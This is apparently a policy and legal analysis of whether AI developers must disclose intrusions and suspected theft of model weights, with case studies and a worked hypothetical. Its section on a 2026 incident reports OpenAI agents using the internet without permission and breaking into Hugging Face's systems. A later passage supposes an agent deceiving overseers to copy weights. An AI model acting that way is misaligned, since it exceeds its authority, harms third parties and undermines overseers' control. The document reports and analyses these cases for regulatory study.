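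Suppose a signatory becomes aware of a theft on Monday 2 November 2026. Its first report is due by Saturday 7 November, and if it files that day, its first update is due by 5 December. Microsoft still had no answer nine months into its investigation of the stolen signing key. A signatory in the same position would have sent about nine updates by then, and could have to keep sending them until it and the regulator agreed to treat the theft as resolved. In California, the same developer would not have to send any updates, even after a fatal incident.

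By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident duty, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to companies that have not signed. The five-day deadline does not bind them, but they have to show in some other way that they report without undue delay. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

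Reports made in Europe could also reach the United States. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign authorities under suitable agreements. If such an agreement existed, the US government might learn of a theft from an American company through the EU.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

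Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as being "in tension with" the administration's efforts but does not call it invalid.

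Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Mission Local, and in November California was planning to extend SB 53. The December 2025 order does not require anyone to report stolen weights. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a reporting duty, little would change for silent thefts, since the states do not require reports of those now. The larger effect would be that states could no longer adopt the amendments critics want.

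SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer may then choose to comply with the federal standards instead. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI. The forthcoming federal rule on critical infrastructure has a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but it might not qualify because its purpose is general cybersecurity.

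Federal contracts can also override California's reporting duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that had agreed with a federal agency to keep security incidents secret might be unable to tell the state even about a theft of weights that led to a death.

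## What AI companies have disclosed after intrusions

California will not publish its first summary of AI incident reports until 2027, so the best evidence of how AI companies behave after an intrusion is what they have told the public, mostly by choice. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI are the best-documented companies, and they handled their intrusions very differently. Fireworks' case involved model weights.

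### OpenAI, 2023: stolen know-how and no notice

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting in April 2023 and, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times reported the intrusion about 15 months later, citing two anonymous people familiar with it. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

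Those two people said the executives decided not to go public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

The first reason matches the law fairly well, because no disclosure law seems to have applied:

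- The SEC had not yet adopted Item 1.05, which in any case does not cover private companies like OpenAI.
- The forum presumably contained employees' names, but the GDPR applies to a foreign company mainly when it handles data about people in the EU whom it serves or monitors.
- US state breach laws protect specified personal details, such as social security and driving licence numbers.
- The AI laws came later. Even today SB 53 would not require a report, because the intruder took ideas instead of weights and nobody was hurt.

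A company can therefore lose some of its most valuable secrets without having to notify anyone, while losing a few hundred driving licence numbers would require it to notify their owners. The theft also supports the warning by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that know-how is hard to guard.

The second reason is weaker. OpenAI was relying on its own belief about who the intruder was, which the FBI might have been able to test, and private individuals can also sell what they steal. By the threshold formula, a confidential report to the FBI would have been worthwhile even if serious harm was unlikely. The case for a public announcement was less clear because customers didn't need to change their passwords and other thieves would have learned where to look. But an announcement might have prompted rival developers to check their own forums.

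Some employees were alarmed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed work on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure and the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

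How much the theft mattered depends partly on how dangerous the technology was. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival developer Anthropic, told the newspaper in 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest model. That makes OpenAI's silence in 2023 easier to understand. Models have since become far more capable, so similar silence would be harder to defend.

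### Hugging Face, May 2024: a notice based on suspicion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also hosts users' applications in a service called Spaces. Users store "secrets" there, which are the passwords and access keys their applications need. On Friday 31 May 2024, the company reported in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and had "suspicions" that someone could have reached some of the secrets.

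Hugging Face revoked some of its own access tokens that were among the secrets and emailed the affected users. It advised all users to replace their keys, hired outside investigators, and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. TechTarget's headline, *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*, fairly summarized what the public knew.

The GDPR may have required Hugging Face to report the incident to data protection authorities, because an access token belongs to an identifiable account holder. But the company only suspected that someone had accessed the secrets, so it may not yet have been "aware" of a breach in the EDPB's sense, and may have reported before it had to. It probably had no duty to announce the incident publicly.

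An early warning made sense because users could act on it. A stolen key is dangerous until its owner replaces it, which takes a few minutes. If a needed warning is worth 20 times the trouble caused by a needless one, then under the threshold formula a company should give notice whenever the probability that the warning is needed is above about 5%. Customers have no similar remedy when a developer's model weights may have been stolen.

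Hugging Face promised to keep investigating. Six months later it had added no findings to the notice, so readers still could not tell whether anyone had taken the secrets.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. The table is based on both companies' notices and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

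| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion earlier that week, announces it |
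| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its models also used accounts on other companies' services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. The company said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had checked that its published software was clean. It believed an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model had powered it. It had informed law enforcement.

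This incomplete notice probably helped OpenAI's investigators, who could compare the agents' activity with a public description of the attack. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, the investigators might have taken longer to make the connection. However, OpenAI discovered the problem through its own alert three days after the notice, not through the notice itself.

OpenAI (2026) called its statement of 21 July preliminary, and its account changed over the next five weeks. The company first blamed a combination of models, including "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August it described the prototype as the main cause, and as comparable in scale to one of its existing models. The August account also included the warning signs from May, which were not in the first statement.

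OpenAI's disclosure came soon after the alert of 19 July, but people inside the company had seen part of the problem almost two months earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant those earlier observations were. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter after a similar internal failure, but no regulator has publicly claimed that OpenAI missed a deadline.

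Journalists and AI executives wanted more information sooner. The FBI declined to comment on 23 July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The next day, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it about a month later. It also had outside research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

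When OpenAI published its report, it was still reviewing why its staff had not connected the early signs. It reported that the agents had obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face and had copied some private test data into a public dataset. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that day that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

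It is unclear whether any law required either company to disclose the incident publicly. Hugging Face would have had duties under the GDPR if the intrusion affected personal data. California considered the incident below SB 53's threshold. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is the most likely source of a duty to report, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model helped to cause. If the code applies to models still being tested internally, OpenAI had five days from about 20 July to file a first report, which was due by 25 July. But that report would have gone to regulators, so the public would still have depended on OpenAI's own statement.

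### Fireworks AI, October and November 2026

Fireworks AI runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and lets them train models. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It published a first notice on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The intruder had reached secrets that a limited number of customers had stored with the company. Fireworks' main reassurance in the notice was that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or traffic (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

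A second intrusion followed on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. On 9 November Fireworks published an updated notice covering both intrusions. It had now found that intruders had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks had informed law enforcement and linked the activity to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models.

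Within a month, Fireworks therefore went from having no evidence of access to customers' models to confirming access to some weights. The first notice may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, attributes the loss of weights to the second intrusion, which came two weeks after that notice. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes it to the first. If Claims Journal is right, Fireworks reassured customers on 9 October before its investigation had found the access.

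"Incomplete" weights could also mean two things. The intruders may have reached only some of a finished model's files, which would usually be of little use to them. Or they may have reached all the files of a model still in training, which they could run, although it would perform worse than the final version. David and Cornelißen both write of incomplete weights, while 杨 uses a Chinese word that means "unfinished". An affected customer would need to know which meaning is correct to judge the damage.

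Reports also differ on whether the intruders copied anything. David writes that they "reached" the weights, whereas Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a theft of billing information and AI-specific data. The reports show that intruders had access to some customers' weights, but not how much they took or whose models were involved. Because Fireworks mainly works with open models, the weights were presumably customised versions of models that anyone can download. If so, the customers' main loss would be whatever their own training had added.

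Many people learned of the breach from Fireworks' customers, not Fireworks. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to analyse how people used Notion's AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a timeline. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed the full set of data accessed. Notion found customers' AI chats in that set and contacted the affected customers on 9 November. They made up less than 1% of its workspaces.

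Notion's quick deletion protected it against further theft but could have destroyed evidence of what the intruders had been able to see. Fireworks was still able to supply the affected data four days later. A defence contractor in the same position would have had to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.

Notion also had trouble knowing its own exposure because it did not know that Fireworks had kept some of its data. Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep any, as Cornelißen reports, and Notion learned otherwise only during the investigation. A company that believes its supplier keeps none of its data has little reason to suspect a loss, even if its own logs are good.

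Uber's notices had a clearer legal basis because state breach laws cover driving licence numbers. Uber traced an intrusion into its driving licence records to Fireworks' credentials. David's timeline shows that Uber's supplier alerted it on 9 October and that Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November, 32 days later. No equivalent law required a public notice about the weights. Item 1.05 does not apply to Fireworks because it is a private company. Fireworks is also probably not a frontier developer under SB 53, since it mostly runs models that others have trained. The GDPR would matter only if the weights contained personal data.

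Fireworks has not explained how someone first obtained its credentials, and it has warned that its investigation may find more.

### Who learned first, and what stayed open

| Incident | When the public learned | How the account changed | What remained unsettled in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | About 15 months after staff, through the press | OpenAI had published no account | Who the intruder was, and whether anyone else received the secrets |
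| Hugging Face, 2024 | Within a week of detection | No findings added in the next six months | Whether anyone took users' secrets |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 | Within days of Hugging Face's detection, and two days after OpenAI's alert | OpenAI revised its description of the model and added earlier warning signs | Why OpenAI's staff did not connect those signs |
| Fireworks, 2026 | 3 days after discovering the first intrusion, 16 days after the second | No evidence of access to models became access to incomplete weights | Whose weights, how complete they were, and whether intruders copied them |

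The fastest notices were ones that outsiders could act on. Hugging Face's and Fireworks' users needed to replace their keys, and would have blamed the company if a thief had used those keys first. The designs stolen from OpenAI were its own, and outsiders had no obvious reason to ask about them. Three companies are too few to prove a pattern, but the difference fits their incentives. It also suggests that a developer would be slow to voluntarily disclose a suspected theft of its own weights, since customers would have nothing to replace.

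Quick disclosures were not always complete. Microsoft and F5 also left questions open in their filings, but the SEC rule required them to supply missing required information later. Hugging Face had no such obligation to update its 2024 notice. OpenAI followed up its 2026 statement far more thoroughly, probably in part because the incident was prominent and a second company was investigating it.

These incidents are also a biased sample, because the table can't include intrusions that companies kept secret. The public knows about the 2023 theft only because two people talked to a newspaper.

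### Whether anyone has stolen a leading developer's weights

As of December 2026, no theft of a leading AI developer's secret weights has been publicly confirmed. The Fireworks breach comes closest among these cases, but the weights belonged to customers of a hosting company. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked online in 2023, but Meta had already been sharing them with approved researchers.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Distillation means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. It reproduces some of the model's abilities without taking its weights. It also leaves the questions in the developer's records, which may be one reason the public has heard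 more about distillation than about theft of weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because such a theft can easily stay secret. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one theft has occurred, and that a theft would have had a 25% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their 20% estimate only to about 16%.

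## A suspected theft of model weights, taken through each rule

No leading AI developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its secret weights, so this section applies the rules to a hypothetical one. The developer in this case has shares listed in the United States, users in Europe and a contract with the Pentagon.

### The case

At 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, an engineer notices that somebody has been using a maintenance account to sign in to a server that holds the weights of the developer's best model, which take up 1 terabyte. Nobody on staff can explain the sign-ins. Network equipment recorded 400 gigabytes of encrypted data leaving the server between 27 and 29 October for addresses the developer does not recognise. The server's own logs for those three days are missing.

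By 15:00 on Thursday 5 November, the investigators roughly estimate a 60% chance that an outsider used the account and, if so, a 50% chance that the outsider copied a usable set of weights. A theft is therefore 30% likely. The most likely innocent explanation is that one of the developer's own AI agents moved the files while doing its job and left no record of why. Real developers may face this kind of doubt more often in future. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on its model Claude for tasks such as software engineering.

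The 400 gigabytes could hold the whole model, even though they are only 40% of the size of the files. A model needs nearly all its weights, but an intruder can shrink the files before sending them. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the server holds about 500 billion of them. Rounding each one to 4 bits reduces the set to 250 gigabytes, and a rounded model usually performs only a little worse than the original. The traffic would also have been easy to overlook. Spread over three days, 400 gigabytes is about 12 megabits a second, roughly what one ultra-high-definition video stream uses.

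Rounding 500 billion numbers keeps a server's processors busy, so records of processor use could help show whether the intruder did it, if the developer keeps those records on another machine. If the developer already stores the weights at 4 bits, an intruder could not have shrunk them much further, and the 400 gigabytes would be at most a partial copy.

### Which developers the SEC rule reaches

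Item 1.05 applies to this developer because its shares trade publicly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been public for years, and two more companies with leading models went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic filed its registration on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

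OpenAI is still private, so Item 1.05 does not yet apply to it. It had filed confidentially for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. The SEC's antifraud rule still covers private share sales, and OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion. While its investigators suspected a theft, it could not safely assure investors that its weights were secure.

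On 2 November, the date of the hypothetical discovery, Anthropic was partway between private and public. It had published its prospectus but not yet sold any shares. A company at that stage does not have to file Form 8-K, but it can be liable to buyers if its prospectus leaves out a material fact that investors need to avoid being misled, even if the omission was a mistake.

A listed company doesn't have to disclose every serious theft, because materiality is judged against the whole company. Suppose two companies are each worth $1 trillion, but one is entirely an AI business and the other has a fifth of its value in AI. A theft that destroys 5% of the AI business's value would cost the first company $50 billion and the second $10 billion. If there is a 30% chance that the theft happened, the expected losses are 1.5% and 0.3% of the companies' value. A diversified company such as Alphabet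 or SpaceX could therefore reasonably stay silent about an incident that Anthropic would have to disclose.

### What Anthropic's prospectus says about stolen weights

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) concern risks, according to Nolan. In Zhou's summary of the China-related risks, *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, and tells investors that third parties have tried to copy or extract its models, partly by sending them systematic queries. Copying could let competitors offer cheaper products and reproduce the models' abilities without Anthropic's safety controls. Neither Nolan nor Zhou reports that Anthropic disclosed an actual theft of weights.

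Companies list nearly every imaginable danger in a prospectus, so a warning is little evidence that a theft is likely, though it is some evidence of how much one would matter. According to Zhou, Anthropic also warned that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology, or even being perceived to fail, could bring regulatory action, reputational damage and lost business. After telling investors this, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that they would not care about a probable theft.

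Such warnings become risky once a company suspects that the event they describe has already happened, as Unisys learned. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in *In re Facebook* (2023) that a company can mislead investors by presenting improper access to data as only a possibility when it has already occurred, even if no harm has yet followed. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

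In the invented case, the developer knows about unexplained sign-ins, missing logs and a large transfer of data, but not whether a theft has happened. If its next quarterly report repeated that intruders "could" obtain its weights and mentioned none of this, an investor who later learned of the theft would have a plausible complaint. The SEC's spring proposals could remove this problem, though unhelpfully, by letting newly listed companies leave risk factors out of their regular reports.

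### Whether the suspected theft is material

The Supreme Court's test in *Basic* weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude. Suppose the invented developer is worth $1 trillion and a real theft would on average cost it 5% of that, or $50 billion. The expected loss is $15 billion at a 30% chance of theft and $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, at a 2% chance.

The loss depends on who ends up with the copy, so outcomes vary widely around the average. The figures in this table are invented, but they add up to the same $50 billion.

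| What happens to the copy | Chance if the theft is real | Loss to the company | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency uses it quietly | 70% | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| A competitor uses it to build products | 25% | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| Someone publishes it | 5% | $360 billion | $18 billion |

If the probability of theft is 30%, the company has a 1.5% chance of losing more than a third of its value through publication. Many investors would want to know that, even if they considered an expected loss of 1.5% minor.

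The developer can reasonably argue that the theft is immaterial. It still has the original model and can keep charging its customers, who notice nothing. A thief needs a great deal of computing power to serve the model to many users, and cannot sell it openly in countries where the developer could sue. The stolen model will also fall behind as the developer releases better ones. Competitors can already copy some of the model's abilities by querying it, so the theft may give them less than the size of the theft suggests. In Block's sample of cyber filings, the shares of large companies did not fall on average.

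Ordinary price movements can also be far larger than the expected loss. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's share price reached $114.99, then fell 17% to about $95 by mid-afternoon. A 1.5% loss would be hard to notice among movements that large. But first-day trading is unusually volatile, and the legal test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, which need not affect the share price.

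The opposing argument is that the developer's value depends on having something its competitors don't. After a theft, the developer still has the weights and can keep selling the model, but someone else could now sell it too. The SEC recognised that such harm may come later. F5's shares fell after it announced the theft of its source code, although investors may have been partly worried about its customers' safety. A thief could also use the weights to cause a disaster. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that insurers may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a developer held responsible for one might have to pay much of the cost itself.

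On these figures, the suspicion is probably material at 30% and probably not at 2%. The model is the developer's most valuable asset, the harm in the worst outcomes is very large, and the SEC tells companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors. The case for materiality would be weaker if the server held an old model the developer was about to retire, and stronger if it held an unreleased one well ahead of the competition.

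Announcing an unproven theft need not mislead investors. If investors shared the 30% estimate, the announcement would cut the company's value by $15 billion. A later finding that nothing was stolen would restore the $15 billion, and proof of theft would remove another $35 billion. These two changes cancel out on average (0.7 × 15 = 0.3 × 35), so the price after the announcement would be fair. In practice, companies do not publish such estimates, and investors may assume the worst when a company says it doesn't know whether its weights were stolen.

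### When the developer would have to file

The developer can reasonably spend some days gathering the evidence it still expects, by identifying the unknown addresses, asking its engineering teams about the sign-ins and looking for records of processor use. Suppose it learns that 390 of the 400 gigabytes went to a data centre that one of its own teams had just rented. The other 10 gigabytes could not hold even a heavily reduced copy of the weights, and the investigators lower the chance of theft to 2%. The developer could then decide that the incident was immaterial and file nothing.

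If these inquiries produce no answers, waiting longer will not help. The developer might argue that it has not yet discovered an "incident", because an incident requires unauthorised activity and its own agent may have been responsible. That argument weakens each day that nobody can find the agent or explain what it was doing. If the developer decides on Thursday 12 November that the incident is material, it must file by Wednesday 18 November.

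The filing should describe the sign-ins, the traffic and the missing logs, and state that the developer has not determined whether anyone copied the weights. Saying only that there is "no evidence" of theft would be literally defensible but would omit why evidence is lacking. If the developer has not yet decided whether the incident is material, it can announce it under Item 8.01.

The developer could also ask the Attorney General for a delay, perhaps because investigators are secretly watching the account in case the outsider returns. But it would struggle to justify a delay without knowing whether the outsider exists. Anthropic might have a further difficulty because it is in court against the Defense Department, and its request would go to the Justice Department, which represents the government in such cases.

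### Whether model weights contain personal data

The GDPR applies to the suspected theft only if the weights, or something stored with them, contain personal data. The model may be able to reproduce some of the text about real people that it was trained on, even though the weights are numbers and nobody can find a person's name by opening the file.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB said that whether a model is anonymous must be decided case by case. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB expects the developer to document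 why its model qualifies.

A large language model would have difficulty passing this test, because research shows that such models can reproduce personal details from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with the early model GPT-2 and examined the 1,800 passages that looked most likely to be memorised. More than 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data, and some contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced training text instead, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. About 17% of the outputs the researchers tested contained memorised personal details.

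Both studies concern old models, and developers have since removed more duplicate text from their training data and blocked known tricks. But blocking works only while the developer controls access. A thief with the weights can remove the model's learned refusals, send it unlimited queries and see the probability it assigns to every possible next word. A model might therefore be anonymous behind the developer's filters but not once somebody steals it. The EDPB's test covers this case because it includes people who access a model without the developer's permission.

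Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On that view, a theft of weights alone is never a personal data breach, although people could still object to the model's output about them. The extraction studies are hard to reconcile with this view, because a model that reproduces someone's telephone number has kept it in some recoverable form.

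Later court rulings have mixed implications. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data about people can be personal data for an organisation that can identify those people but not for a recipient that cannot. This helps a developer whose model has memorised only coded records. It helps much less if the model has memorised text containing a name, because the name identifies the person to any reader.

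Two copyright cases dealt more directly with what weights contain. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and treated the lyrics as copied into the weights. A week earlier, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. The rulings concern different models and laws, and neither decides what counts as personal data. Together they suggest that a court would look at what a particular model can reproduce.

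It is safest to assume that the invented developer's weights contain some personal data. Models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so much of this personal data would concern well-known people and would already be public. The developer could argue that another copy is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but that argument would be weak if it had also trained the model on users' private conversations. It should also check what else was on the server, because a single folder of users' chats would bring the incident within the GDPR whether or not the weights contain personal data.

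### Whether a 30% suspicion amounts to awareness

The developer's 72 hours begin once it is reasonably certain that the incident has compromised personal data. A 30% chance of theft is well short of that. But unauthorised access also counts as a breach under the GDPR, and the investigators estimate a 60% chance that an outsider was on the server.

It isn't clear that 60% is enough either. The phrase suggests a higher standard than "more likely than not", and an intruder could have been on the server without opening the files. A regulator could reply that the developer has unexplained sign-ins, an unexplained transfer and missing logs, and may never be more certain than this. If the regulator were right, the developer would have been aware by Thursday 5 November at 15:00 and would have to notify by Sunday 8 November at 15:00.

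The developer should not multiply the 60% chance that someone accessed the weights by the chance that weights are personal data. If its lawyers put the second figure at 50%, it would wrongly conclude that a breach is only 30% likely. Whether weights are personal data is a legal question with one answer, even if nobody knows it yet. If a court later holds that these weights contained personal data, it will consider how sure the developer was that someone had accessed them, not how sure its lawyers were about the law.

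An interim notice would still be worthwhile, as it was for the retailer, and could describe both the legal and the factual doubt. The developer has much less reason to write to individuals. It may not know whose data the model has memorised, and a high risk to those people seems unlikely unless the server also held private conversations. If the developer's main European establishment is in Ireland, it sends the notice to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

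### HIPAA's four factors as a borrowed test

HIPAA does not cover model weights, but its presumption of breach suits a case with missing evidence. Under that presumption, the incident would count as a theft unless the developer could show that the weights had probably not been compromised.

- The information is a complete set of weights for the developer's best model. In HIPAA terms it is closer to a list of social security numbers than to a list of appointments, because a thief can use it immediately.
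- Nobody knows who used the account. The developer could relax if the user turned out to be an employee or a contractor with a duty of secrecy, but an intruder capable of reaching this server may well work for a foreign state.
- Evidence that someone acquired the weights is inconclusive. The transfer was big enough for a usable copy, and the logs that might show what it contained are missing.
- The developer can close the account and look for other ways in, but it cannot recall a copy or make one useless.

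None of the factors helps the developer, so the presumption still applies at 30%. If the team with the rented data centre comes forward, the third factor changes sharply, and at 2% the developer could reasonably claim a low probability of compromise. This would also settle the SEC question. If the team doesn't come forward, the developer keeps weighing evidence under the SEC rule until it reaches a judgement, but under the borrowed presumption it must report when its time runs out.

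HIPAA's choice of whom to notify does not carry over as well, because the public can do nothing about stolen weights. The FBI could investigate, intelligence agencies could look for a foreign copy, and other developers could search their own systems for the same intruder. HIPAA's presumption would therefore work best with a confidential report to the government, which could warn other developers without naming the one that reported the theft.

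HIPAA's 60 days would be too long for that purpose. By then an intruder could have hidden the files or copied them many times, and the companies that carried the traffic might have deleted their records. A deadline of about three days for a short first report, as in the defence clause, would preserve more evidence.

### Whether the presumption would cause constant false alarms

The obvious objection is that large AI companies see strange activity every day. If they had to treat each incident as a theft until they proved it harmless, officials would receive many reports about misconfigured backups and forgetful engineers. AI agents that open files and move data on their own make the problem worse.

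The trigger for reporting matters a lot, as some invented figures show. Suppose ten companies hold weights worth stealing, and each gets 200 alerts a year on the servers that hold them. If staff explain 95% of the alerts within a day, 100 a year remain unexplained across the ten companies. Suppose two of those are real thefts. Reporting all 100 would then produce 98 needless reports, which would be worthwhile only if a needed report does at least 49 times as much good as a needless one does harm.

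Suppose the presumption applies only if unexplained access coincides with missing logs or with an unexplained transfer large enough to contain a usable copy. If that leaves ten reports a year and both thefts are among them, one report in five is right, and the benefit of a correct report needs to be only four times the harm of a false one. Officials could easily read ten short reports. But the narrower trigger would miss an intruder who left the logs alone and sent the weights out in small amounts over several months, so the rule would need to count the total transferred over a long period.

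The objection is much stronger against public notices, because investors could not tell the two thefts from the other 98. A presumption that would be unreasonable for Form 8-K could therefore be sensible for a report to the FBI.

A company could also avoid reports by accepting weak explanations. If "an agent probably did it" is enough to close an alert, staff under pressure will often use that explanation. The rule would need to require a written explanation with some supporting evidence, such as the agent's own task record. HIPAA has the same weakness, because hospitals judge their own evidence, but officials could check the files of ten AI companies far more easily than those of thousands of hospitals.

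### The defence contract and the AI laws

In the invented case, the server also holds a version of the model that the developer adapted for the Pentagon with controlled technical data. The defence clause therefore applies, and it requires a report when copying "may have occurred". Counted from the engineer's discovery, the deadline is 09:00 on Thursday 5 November, six hours before the investigators produce their estimate. The developer would have to report whether that estimate was 2% or 30%.

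This part of the case fits some real developers better than others, because a developer without defence work has no equivalent duty to tell the Pentagon about a suspected theft. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Nolan reports, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

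The critical infrastructure law of 2022 may eventually fill part of that gap, if CISA counts AI developers as part of the information technology sector. In their own paperwork, Anthropic gives its industry code as 7372, which the SEC uses for packaged software, and SpaceX gives 7370, for computer programming and data processing. These codes do not bind CISA, but a company that has classed itself as a software business would struggle to argue that it is outside the sector.

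Officials might also hear of the case through export controls. Zhou reports that Anthropic's models may fall under the Commerce Department's export rules, and that the company has voluntarily disclosed past failures to comply. A developer could likewise voluntarily tell the department about a suspected foreign theft, though it is doubtful that a company breaks the export rules when somebody steals from it.

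California's SB 53 doesn't require a report of the suspected theft unless someone has been hurt, though it might require one if the developer's own agent had deceived its overseers to copy the weights. New York's similar law doesn't take effect until January.

The EU's code of practice is the only AI rule that might already require a report. If the developer has signed the code, it has to decide whether a 30% chance of exfiltration is a "reasonable likelihood". Ordinary usage would allow that reading, since people deciding whether to take an umbrella call a 30% chance of rain reasonably likely. If the developer decided on 5 November that the chance was a reasonable likelihood, it would have until 10 November to report.

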